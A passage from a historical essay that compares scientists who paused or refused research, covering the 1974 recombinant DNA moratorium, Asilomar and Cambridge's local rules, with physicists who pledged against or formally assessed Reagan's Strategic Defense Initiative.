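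They asked scientists to weigh carefully any plan to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, because animal DNA often contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. They did not ask anyone to stop such experiments, which Morrow, Cohen and Boyer had already done with frog DNA. The pause therefore covered a few kinds of experiment within one technique, whereas the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training covered every system above a certain level of ability.

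The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them. Nobody could have checked precisely whether that condition was met, but the meeting gave the pause a likely end date, which made it easier to accept. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

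### How well the pause held

Many scientists protested, yet the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The researcher Katja Grace agreed in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), and her evidence was Berg's own account, written thirty years later. There were no inspectors, and anyone who broke the pause had good reason to keep quiet.

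The claim is still believable for university laboratories. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that a "very tiny number of people" did this work. They got plasmids and enzymes from one another, so it would have been hard to start a forbidden experiment without a colleague noticing. They also had to wait only about seven months.

Berg could not have known whether Soviet weapons scientists, working in secret laboratories, were keeping to the pause. The Soviet government had decided around 1969 to build a large biological weapons programme, and it wanted new strains made with recombinant DNA, according to the National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

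Some European biologists had a different complaint. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, reported a colleague's suspicion that the Americans were running "a closed shop". The colleague thought the Americans had obtained the first interesting results and would go on exploring them while telling everyone else to wait. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) takes this quotation from a May 1975 interview with Weissmann. The quotation shows that the suspicion existed, but not that any American group did the deferred experiments in private.

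### Patents during the pause

The pause did not stop Stanford from seeking a patent on the technique. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed the university's patents, read in the *New York Times* that bacteria might one day make insulin. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen to let Stanford apply for a patent. Cohen submitted the details on 24 June, a month before the Berg letter appeared with both his and Boyer's names on it. Stanford filed the application in November, during the pause.

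Berg knew about the application and had reservations, but he also worried that publicity would distract from the discussion of safety. Few others in the field heard of it before the meeting that would decide the future of the pause. Morrow and Robert Helling, another co-author of the early cloning papers, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Morrow asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for. In February 1975 Reimers acknowledged that it was awkward to file a patent while "advising the scientific community to 'go slow'".

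The evidence Yi presents suggests that most of those involved did not intend the pause as a commercial manoeuvre. The patent deadline was about to expire, which explains the timing of the filing without any plot, and Cohen told Stanford's lawyer that any income would go to the university. Still, the European suspicion was partly justified, because scientists who joined the pause gave up experiments while Stanford kept its claim to a technique that others would need once the pause ended. Boyer founded the biotechnology company Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976.

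Cohen later argued that the patent would make the technology safer, because Stanford could require companies with licences to follow the NIH's rules. Reimers had claimed less for the patent, telling the NIH that the main protection against misuse was scientists' own restraint.

### Asilomar and the end of the pause

About 150 people met on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most were American scientists, but company representatives, officials and 16 journalists also attended (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of humans.

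On the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. According to Grace, the talk frightened the audience and made them more willing to agree on rules the next day. The organisers had planned to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly backed the recommendations. Cohen and James Watson voted against them, though Watson had earlier signed the Berg letter before changing his mind.

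The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, scientists would wear laboratory coats and not eat or drink at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks, shower on the way out and treat all waste. The organisers emphasised biological containment even more, which meant using weakened bacteria and plasmids that could not survive or spread outside the laboratory.

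| Experiment | Berg letter, July 1974 | Asilomar statement, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning toxin genes | Defer | Defer |
| Giving human pathogens resistance to further useful antibiotics | Defer, unless the combination exists in nature | Allow at the third or fourth level |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Allow at the third level, with weakened hosts |
| Joining DNA from mammals or birds to plasmids | Weigh carefully | Allow at the third level, with weakened hosts |
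| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate rule | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that can make harmful products | No separate rule | Defer |

The abstainers stopped refusing to do the tumour-virus work but began refusing some experiments that the Berg letter had not singled out. They also said the precautions should start strict and change as knowledge improved.

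### Refusers who wrote the rules

Asilomar is hard to count as a win for either abstention or engagement. The people who stopped work were the field's leading practitioners, they meant to start again, and they controlled much of the negotiation over how. A critic outside molecular biology could not have copied them. Mertz, who gave up recombinant DNA for good and left for England after finishing a doctorate, is closer to a pure abstainer. That refusal helped start the debate, but Mertz had little part in settling it. Comparing Mertz with Berg does not cleanly test permanent against conditional refusal, because Mertz was a student and Berg was a senior professor with a seat on the right committee.

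The NIH had agreed to the abstainers' requests. Its new advisory committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after Asilomar ended. In mid-1976, the NIH issued guidelines that largely followed the conference's recommendations. British officials set up their own committee the day after the Berg letter appeared.

Some of this might have happened even if everyone had kept working. The 1973 complaint was enough to get the Academy to form a committee, and the committee could have requested guidelines without asking anyone to stop. But the pause gave officials a reason to hurry, because prominent scientists were waiting to resume their experiments, and it made the warning more credible, because those scientists were giving something up. The speed of the British response fits this account but does not prove it, since the letter contained both a warning and a refusal.

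NIH-funded laboratories had to follow the guidelines. Private companies did not have to, but they "complied voluntarily", according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). Grace reports the same, relying partly on the account of Baltimore, who had helped design the system.

Scientists had waited seven months in 1974 without any official rule, but some were less patient two years later, when they had commercial rivals in the race to clone the insulin gene. From January to March 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, worked on the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February and went on studying the clones for another month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at around this time found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH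 rules".

Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the strictest containment, because human DNA might carry unknown viruses. Boyer's company, Genentech, had chemists build an artificial gene instead, which avoided the hazard and was not subject to the restriction. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech used the artificial gene to make insulin in bacteria in 1978. Because a participant named the safeguards as a cause, this is some of the best evidence that they affected how people built the technology, in this case by favoring a design that removed the feared hazard.

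### The fight in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in a crowded part of Cambridge for recombinant DNA work at the second-strictest of the NIH's four containment levels. Several of its own biologists objected, including members of Science for the People, a left-wing group that had written to the Asilomar participants to demand that the public have a say. One professor threatened to move offices if the university went ahead. After a local newspaper ran the story in June, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings.

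The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in the city and referred the question to a review board. Most of the board's members came from outside the field, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board judged that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra restrictions and health monitoring. In 1977 the council wrote these conditions into law, banned experiments that needed the strictest containment, and created a committee to oversee the universities (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

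For scientists who wanted to keep working, this moratorium was a ban rather than an abstention. Baltimore, a signatory of the Berg letter, complained to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed: "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took some gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delay. The city's rule changed how scientists worked and where they did some of the work.

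The people of Cambridge won stricter safeguards than the scientists who had started the debate. They used the city's power over public health, which few critics of a technology have. The scientists' earlier refusal also helped, because it is difficult for leading experts to assure people living nearby that research is safe after stopping their own experiments for fear of an accident.

### Relaxing the rules

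By 1977 members of Congress were proposing national laws on recombinant DNA, but Congress passed none. In late 1978 the NIH began to loosen its guidelines. Biologists had learned, for example, that bacteria lack the machinery to read many natural animal genes, which made some of the feared accidents less likely. The NIH kept relaxing the rules as experience grew, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

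Berg estimated in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, with no documented harm to public health. He conceded that "we overestimated the risks", but thought caution had been sensible when nobody had data. The lack of harm cannot settle whether it was sensible, because a precaution against an unlikely disaster may be wise even if the disaster never comes.

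### Foresight, a closed door or a boon to industry

People still disagree about what the episode showed. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, a historian who led the planning of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, describes three common ways of remembering Asilomar: as responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an exercise by an elite that shut others out.

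Berg thought scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work. Imperiale and Casadevall call the result "a remarkable success story" and point to the medicines and crops that followed. This evidence shows that a short pause and strict early rules did not ruin the field, but it cannot show that they prevented any harm, because the field would likely have had the same products and clean record if the experiments had been safe all along.

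Grace investigated whether Asilomar could serve as a model for reducing the risks of AI, using historical sources and interviews with Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church. MIRI, the AI safety institute that published the study, noted that its conclusions had not been separately vetted. Grace found that the organisers met most of their immediate aims and improved laboratory safety in general, but that the dangers they feared were almost non-existent, so it is unclear how well the precautions would have worked against a real threat. For instance, Church and others showed that the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its designers had believed, because it could live off nutrients from dead wild bacteria.

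Grace also doubted whether the scientists would have stopped for longer if the risks had looked worse. They tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous, they wanted to get back to work, and many hoped to prevent government regulation. The 1974 moratorium showed that experts will give up a few experiments for seven months, which is weak evidence that they would give up a whole line of research for years.

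Grace quotes Cohen and Boyer, who both remembered the conference with disgust. Boyer called it a nightmare of accusations and shouting. Cohen compared it to a witch hunt and said people with contrary views were afraid to speak. If Cohen was right, the lopsided vote overstates how much the participants agreed. But both men had an interest in fewer restrictions, and three well-known scientists did vote against the recommendations in front of their colleagues.

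Critics of self-regulation object that the scientists involved too few people and settled too few questions. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which may have secured their autonomy for a while but eventually produced "reactive distrust". There is good evidence that the organisers narrowed the debate. Baltimore ruled two subjects out of order, and the planners considered inviting the biologist Ethan Signer but dropped the idea after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) adds that Matthew Meselson, a leading campaigner against biological weapons, was absent. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) shows that scientists and philosophers had been arguing about cloning and the redesign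 of human beings since around 1960. The conference reduced this debate to a discussion of laboratory accidents.

Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and that scientists had no special authority on other questions. They may well be right that 150 people could not have agreed about human genetic engineering in under four days. But nobody convened a second meeting with the authority to take up the questions the conference had left out, and companies were soon making many of the decisions.

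It is harder to show that self-regulation caused the distrust, because some of it came from the warning itself. In 1981 an alderman in Somerville, next to Cambridge, asked visiting scientists how residents should feel about something that had frightened the experts five years earlier. If the scientists had been secretive in 1974, they might have met less suspicion at first but much more later.

Scheffler draws a different lesson from the Boston area, where strict local rules helped the biotechnology industry settle. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge, despite its tougher rules, because "the battle […] has been fought" there. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its 1977 law, and Biogen worked with the city to restore and extend it. The company accepted inspections and health monitoring, but not a yearly review of its permit, which could have closed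 a plant that had cost millions. A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no such rules. Residents objected so strongly that the company gave up on the site, and after another dispute in Boston it moved to Cambridge in 1982.

Scheffler relies on companies' internal papers and on where they chose to build, which are better evidence of their motives than what executives told the press. However, Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the industry grew quickly in California under looser rules. The Boston cases therefore show that firms can prefer strict, settled rules to an unresolved dispute with local residents, but they don't show that strict rules made the industry grow faster. They also show that safeguards can stay in place after the original worry has faded. About ninety communities in the area had adopted rules on recombinant DNA by 2024, long after the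 NIH had relaxed its own, and many did so to attract companies.

### The call not to make mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be living cells built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Some of the group had worked towards that goal. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and few natural predators could digest them. The scientists wanted funders to refuse to pay for such work unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe.

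Like the Berg letter, the appeal against mirror life came from experts, concerned a hazard that nobody had observed, and allowed for a change of mind. But the signatories of 1974 set out to resume their experiments within months, while the critics of mirror life would be content if such experiments never took place. The critics also acted at a much earlier stage of the research. Berg's committee was trying to stop experiments that colleagues had already planned, whereas in 2024 a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away.

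Mirror life came up again at the anniversary meeting in February 2025, where the biologist Kevin Esvelt contributed to international appeals about it, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*. If the 2024 estimate was right, no laboratory in 2026 is close enough to building a mirror cell to give up much by holding back, so the call for restraint has not yet been seriously tested. Michigan Public reported that Imperiale doubts anyone could repeat Asilomar today, because the tools for altering genes have become cheap and widespread. But building a mirror cell would be far harder than splicing a plasmid, so for now a few experts could still delay it for a long time by refusing to take part.

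## Scientists who refused weapons research, and scientists who advised on it

The biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 had a large say in how the work resumed. Scientists who object to a weapon seldom have as much control, because a government usually pays for the research, can keep it secret and decides how to use the result. They can refuse to work on the weapon, or they can study it and tell the government what is wrong with it. American physicists did both in the 1980s in response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), so SDI is a better test than a case where critics did only one.

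### The atomic bomb and the MIT stoppage

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American project to build an atomic bomb in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and left. By his own account, he agreed to let colleagues think he was going for personal reasons, so they could not take his departure as a protest. The project tested its first bomb seven months later. Rotblat had much more influence after the war. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation in 1995. His refusal gave him moral standing, which he used in decades of engagement with governments and their advisers.

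Scientists who objected from inside the project achieved just as little at the time. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The Franck report also warned of a nuclear arms race. Within a week, four senior scientists who advised the government replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public terms of surrender. Officials held up the petition, and Truman probably never saw it.

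Secrecy prevented the Chicago scientists from appealing to anyone else. After the war they could lobby openly, and they helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote much of the Franck report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which kept public attention on the arms race.

On 4 March 1969, students and professors at MIT stopped their research for a day to discuss the military uses of science. The stoppage was too short to delay any weapon, but the professors involved formed the Union of Concerned Scientists, which later campaigned against the Strategic Defense Initiative. After further protests, MIT gave up its laboratory that designed missile guidance systems, which became an independent company in 1973 and continued the same kind of work.

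### A shield against nuclear missiles

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to destroy missiles in flight. The government set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in January 1984 to find out whether this was possible, and critics called it "Star Wars". Researchers studied directed-energy weapons, which would damage a missile with a laser or particle beam, and kinetic weapons, which would collide with it. A shield for cities would have to be nearly perfect, because each side had tens of thousands of warheads and even one could destroy a city. Critics also expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles, and feared that SDI would undermine the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences.

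In the spring of 1985, SDI's office for basic research, led by the physicist James Ionson, began an energetic campaign to recruit university scientists. The office received about 3,000 inquiries and told potential researchers that the response had been "immediate and overwhelming". According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, Ionson claimed that the universities' participation would add "prestige and credibility" and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program".

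MIT's president, Paul Gray, was furious at the attempt to use universities as political instruments and said, "This university will not be so used." MIT still let individual professors take SDI money, on the understanding that this did not imply the university's approval.

Ionson's claim shows that a programme official thought scientists' endorsement was worth having. Scientists could therefore hope to hurt SDI by withholding it, even if others were willing to do the research.

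### The pledge of non-participation

In May 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against SDI grants. Physicists at the University of Illinois started a similar one, and the two groups merged their petitions. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reproduces the full text of the resulting pledge.

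The signatories argued that nobody could build a defence reliable enough to protect the population, and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race. They expected SDI money to restrict academic freedom, because officials conceded that they might classify any successful project. They wrote that colleagues who disliked SDI but saw no harm in taking its money would lend their institution's name to the programme and "contribute to the political acceptance of SDI". The signatories therefore promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and hoped to "persuade the public and Congress not to support" the programme.

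Unlike the Berg letter, the pledge set no conditions for resuming work. Its organisers wanted Congress to stop funding SDI and were not trying to negotiate a safeguard with the SDI office. As the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* observes, people who only wanted to avoid SDI money could have done so silently.

By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The totals later rose to about 3,850 faculty and senior researchers and 2,850 students and junior researchers. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed when the newspaper report *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* appeared. Philip Anderson, one of several Nobel laureates who signed, said in that report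 that an important aim was to tell the public that scientists did not think SDI would work.

Some of those who refused gave up nothing. The American Physical Society asks whether it is misleading for a student with a grant from elsewhere to renounce SDI money they never intended to seek. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, suggest that many of the physicists who signed had little to do with defence research and got their money from civilian agencies. Their signatures showed a sincere opinion but took no labour away from SDI.

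The people SDI most needed were less willing to refuse. In November 1985, Physics Today reported an estimate by Cornell's head of electrical engineering that a fifth to a quarter of the department's faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. These faculty members worked mostly on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, all relevant to the programme. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, saw SDI as a way to pay for research on growing semiconductor crystals.

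SDI placed work at 81 campuses despite the pledge. By Lakoff and York's figures, universities received only 2.7 per cent of its contract money, while private companies received almost three-quarters. Even if every university had refused, SDI could have spent the other 97 per cent as before. Losing the universities might have hurt basic research more than that percentage suggests, but Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said the programme included very little basic research. This case supports the prediction about replaceability, because the refusers were easy to replace or do without and there is no sign that they delayed the work.

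Scientists at government and company laboratories could do more to slow SDI, but refusing was also riskier for them. They had little control over who paid for their projects, so a pledge to refuse might have meant promising to resign. About 1,600 of them instead signed a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research", without promising to refuse any work themselves. Google employees faced a similar problem in 2018 when they objected to Project Maven, a military contract their employer had already accepted.

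### A survey of physicists who had not volunteered an opinion

A petition is poor evidence of what a whole profession thinks, because people who don't sign may disagree with it, dislike petitions, fear for their grants or never have seen it. Some SDI officials were already saying that the programme's opponents were outside the scientific mainstream.

The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore paid a polling company, Peter D. Hart Research Associates, to survey a random sample of physicists. The pollsters picked names from the 1985 membership directory of the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for physicists in the United States, so a physicist who would never sign a petition was as likely to be chosen as an activist. They interviewed 549 people by telephone for about 25 minutes each. For a sample of that size, the margin of error from chance alone is about four percentage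 points.

The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29. They opposed deploying a system by 62 per cent to 23, and two-thirds thought it unlikely that SDI could protect the whole population. Those who said they knew most about the programme opposed it most strongly. Forty-seven per cent approved of Reagan's overall performance, so general hostility to him does not explain the result.

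The Union of Concerned Scientists was campaigning against SDI, which is a reason to treat the survey with caution, but some of its results did not help the campaign. The physicists favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 per cent to 21, although the signatories of the pledge had promised not to do this work. A person can support such research and still prefer not to do it. Even so, most of the physicists shared the signatories' low opinion of a deployed shield but not their wish to end the whole programme.

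Another poll from the same spring shows why random selection matters. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences who lived in the United States. He told them in his first sentence that SDI was "doomed to failure". Only 36 per cent replied. Of these, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it, a ratio of 23 to one, compared with nearly two to one in the random survey. Academy members may have been more hostile than other physicists, but supporters of SDI also had little reason to answer his letter.

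Scientists found it harder to change the public's mind. In January 1985, 62 per cent of Americans told CBS News and the *New York Times* that a Star Wars system could work. In November, after six months of campaigning on campuses, 58 per cent still thought so. That drop could easily be due to chance.

### Pressure on colleagues, and pressure from the Pentagon

Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had earlier directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had deep concerns about SDI but disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged "extreme caution" in pressing colleagues about what research to do and whose money to take. Academics depend on one another's judgement for publication and promotion, and Ruina feared they would start to judge research by whether they agreed with its cause rather than on its academic merit alone.

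The danger was greatest for junior researchers in departments where most of the senior professors had signed. But the pledge bound only those who signed it, and opponents of SDI at Cornell dropped an early idea to ban the research from campus. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to work on SDI. The university did prohibit SDI's managers from classifying research done on campus and from using Cornell's name in publicity. These rules addressed Ionson's hope of borrowing universities' prestige without stopping anyone from applying for a grant.

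Signing the pledge could put a scientist's other military funding at risk. Donald Hicks, the under-secretary of defence responsible for research, told a Senate committee in July 1985 that he was not keen to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". Physicists discussed his remark at an APS meeting the following spring, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*. If officials had applied that policy widely, academics with military grants for other work would have had to choose between keeping those grants and criticising SDI.

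Military funding was also becoming harder to avoid. The Defense Department's share of federal support for university research rose from 11.6 per cent in 1980 to 16.7 per cent in 1986, and students complained that they could not find jobs outside military research. At the APS meeting, the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz proposed that physicists worldwide "strike" by gradually withdrawing from everything that contributed to the arms race. The audience listened with friendly tolerance but did not take up the idea. Aviva Brecher, one of the organisers, thought it would be ridiculous to stop teaching physics because people could misuse it.

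### The American Physical Society's study

The APS had decided in November 1983, long before the pledge, to study directed-energy weapons. Richard DeLauer, then the Pentagon's head of research, encouraged the work and hoped that an independent study would help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims". Its chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Their group included scientists from military and nuclear weapons laboratories. SDI's managers gave the group access to secret information, but two private foundations and the APS itself paid for the study.

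Because the physicists had access to secrets, the government had to approve their text, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. The group submitted a manuscript of more than 800 pages on 25 September 1986, believing it contained nothing secret. In December, SDI officials said roughly half of it was classified. The two sides went through it paragraph by paragraph just before Christmas, and the physicists replaced disputed passages with their own calculations or references to published work.

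In January an SDI official announced that the report would be out in a couple of weeks. Lawyers and officials from several departments and all three armed services then read it again. On 21 March Patel received a censored version, which the group rejected because it left out material they considered crucial. After further negotiation the Pentagon restored some of the deleted material, and the APS published the report on 23 April 1987. Several of the physicists accused Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's office of delaying it for political reasons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*. A member of the group instead explained the delay by saying that few people want to read an 800-page report. Some SDI staff had pushed other officials to hurry.

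The APS's review committee judged that the final deletions were tiny. The main loss was a detailed discussion of some ways an attacker could defeat the weapons. Because the group had seen the secret evidence, the committee could also assure readers that nothing hidden from the public would overturn the conclusions. Refusal alone would not have enabled the pledge's signatories to give that assurance.

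Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis compared what each weapon would need with what engineers had achieved in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*. Excimer lasers, which emit ultraviolet light, had produced about 10 kilojoules per pulse. A ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times as much. Chemical lasers needed at least 100 times more power. Particle-beam accelerators needed about 100 times the voltage and the ability to run for a much larger share of the time. Aiming, tracking and power supply would need improvements of similar size, and engineers would also have to make all the parts work together.

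The group found too little information to decide whether such weapons were possible, and estimated that an informed decision would take "a decade or more of intensive research". Asked at a press conference whether SDI would work, Patel said that the group did not know "what 'it' is and what 'works' means". The group also warned that rushing into engineering would freeze the technology at an inadequate level and use up money that could go to better ideas.

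### Attacks on the study

The *New York Times* put the study on its front page. Physics Today's *APS Star Wars study given prominent coverage in US press* quotes the *Boston Globe*, which called it the first assessment of SDI by scientists with "no apparent political stance on the nuclear arms race" and noted that five of the scientists came from weapons laboratories. This credibility was the chief advantage of engagement. A reader could dismiss the pledge as the opinion of people who disliked Reagan's policies, but a panel with members from the Air Force and the nuclear weapons laboratories was harder to dismiss on those grounds.

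Supporters of SDI attacked the study anyway. The congressman Henry Hyde circulated a claim that the group had overestimated the power needs of orbiting weapons by a factor of 30, but the disagreement was about a factor of two, according to Physics Today (1987). In May Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, told Republican congressmen that the study was not objective because some of the group's members and reviewers opposed SDI or had privately expressed doubts. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, said that the study's errors all made SDI look further from success than it was.

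The most careful critic was Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos laboratory, whose 60-page paper supplied Wood's technical arguments. Canavan disowned the political accusations and said the fault was "not in the panel's politics but in its math". He had found a real mistake in the figure for chemical lasers. The group had originally given the correct power, but SDI officials changed it during the security review. The officials relented after a magazine published the true figure, and the physicists then corrected one chapter but forgot the summary. By the correct figure, the best chemical lasers fell short of the minimum by a factor of about 20, not the 100 implied by the summary. Patel maintained that the conclusion still held because higher powers would bring new problems.

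*Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected instead that the study covered lasers and particle beams but not kinetic weapons, which might be ready in the 1990s. The study did leave out kinetic weapons, as its reviewers had acknowledged. SDI's managers had moved towards them while the physicists were working, so by the time the report appeared it addressed a less urgent part of the programme. An outside group that spends years on a study risks finishing after officials' priorities have changed.

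The APS's governing council made the study easier to attack by issuing its own statement against early deployment at the same time. In *The APS Council and the DEW study*, published in Physics Today, some members of the study group protested that the council had attached its policy opinions to a selective summary of their findings. Readers might think the physicists had studied questions they had deliberately avoided.

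Lakoff and York conclude that the critics did not undermine the study's main findings. York was a member of the study's review committee, so their judgment is not independent. But Canavan's corrections were far too small to close hundredfold or ten-thousandfold gaps, and many of his other objections depended on different assumptions about how a future system would work.

Scientists employed by the programme found it harder to get their advice heard. Roy Woodruff managed weapons work at Livermore, where researchers hoped to use a nuclear explosion to power an X-ray laser. He believed that Wood and Edward Teller, the laboratory's most famous physicist, were giving senior officials overoptimistic accounts of the laser's progress. When his superiors would not let him correct those accounts, Woodruff resigned from the post in October 1985, but his complaint became public only years later. Government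 investigators then found that several Livermore officials, including Woodruff, had made statements as optimistic as Teller's. The APS group, by contrast, had an independent publisher and its own money, so it could reject a censored text and keep negotiating.

### What Congress paid for

The table shows what the Pentagon had planned to spend on missile defence before Reagan's speech, what the administration later requested for SDI, and what Congress granted. The figures, from Physics Today's *SDI* (January 1987), include money for the Energy Department. Each fiscal year began the previous October.

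| Fiscal year | Earlier plan | Request | Granted | Share of request granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.74 billion | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 81% |
| 1986 | $2.10 billion | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 78% |
| 1987 | $2.55 billion | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 65% |

Hildreth's report for Congress, *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987), gives slightly different totals for the last two years, but the pattern is the same. Congress cut every request, most deeply for 1987. The budget still more than doubled in two years, so SDI was growing, but more slowly than Reagan wanted.

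The earlier plan gives a rough idea of what missile defence spending might have been without SDI. By 1987 Congress was granting only about $1 billion a year more than the Pentagon had planned to request. The comparison is imperfect, because the Pentagon never submitted that plan and Congress might have cut it too.

### What explains the cuts

Congress made the first cut in 1984, before the campaign began, so the pledge cannot explain it. The pledge also does not explain why Congress wanted to cut the 1986 budget. In April 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation* reported that opponents were ready to argue that the federal deficit was large and that SDI had spent only 2.5 per cent of its money five months into the fiscal year. Congress then cut the 1986 request by 22 per cent, not much more than the 19 per cent it had cut the year before.

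If the pledge affected funding, the 35 per cent cut for 1987 is the most likely example. The organisers announced their totals in Washington in May 1986, two months after the results of the random survey came out. That month 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, wrote that SDI's budget had "outpaced the progress in technology" and that the administration was rushing towards a decision on development. Their complaint was closer to the laboratory scientists' letter, and to the view of the surveyed physicists, who wanted research but not deployment, than to the pledge, whose signatories wanted Congress to withdraw its support altogether. The senators may have listened to scientists, but they could also have reached this view from the budget and the test results.

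Cost was at least as important. A new law to reduce the deficit forced automatic cuts across the government. Reagan could protect SDI's Pentagon budget from them in fiscal 1986, but not in 1987. The administration had also asked for 35 per cent more than the year before, so Congress could cut the request deeply and still increase the programme's funding.

Technical problems made the requests harder to defend. Aides to three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people who worked on SDI and found nothing to justify officials' talk of "amazing" progress. The aides blamed changes in the programme on technical failures, while SDI's managers blamed budget cuts. Both could be right, since a project that is going badly is an obvious one to cut. SDI officials had also told the Senate that they might need up to 2,000 shuttle launches to put a system into orbit, but after the loss of *Challenger*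 in January 1986, NASA hoped to work up to 16 a year. By talking to the aides, some of those who stayed in the programme may have influenced Congress without protesting in public.

Some members of Congress thought SDI threatened the 1972 arms control treaty, but others thought it gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. At a meeting in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Reagan deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The meeting explains little of the cut in SDI's funding, because Congress passed the 1987 budget that same month, after most of the argument over it.

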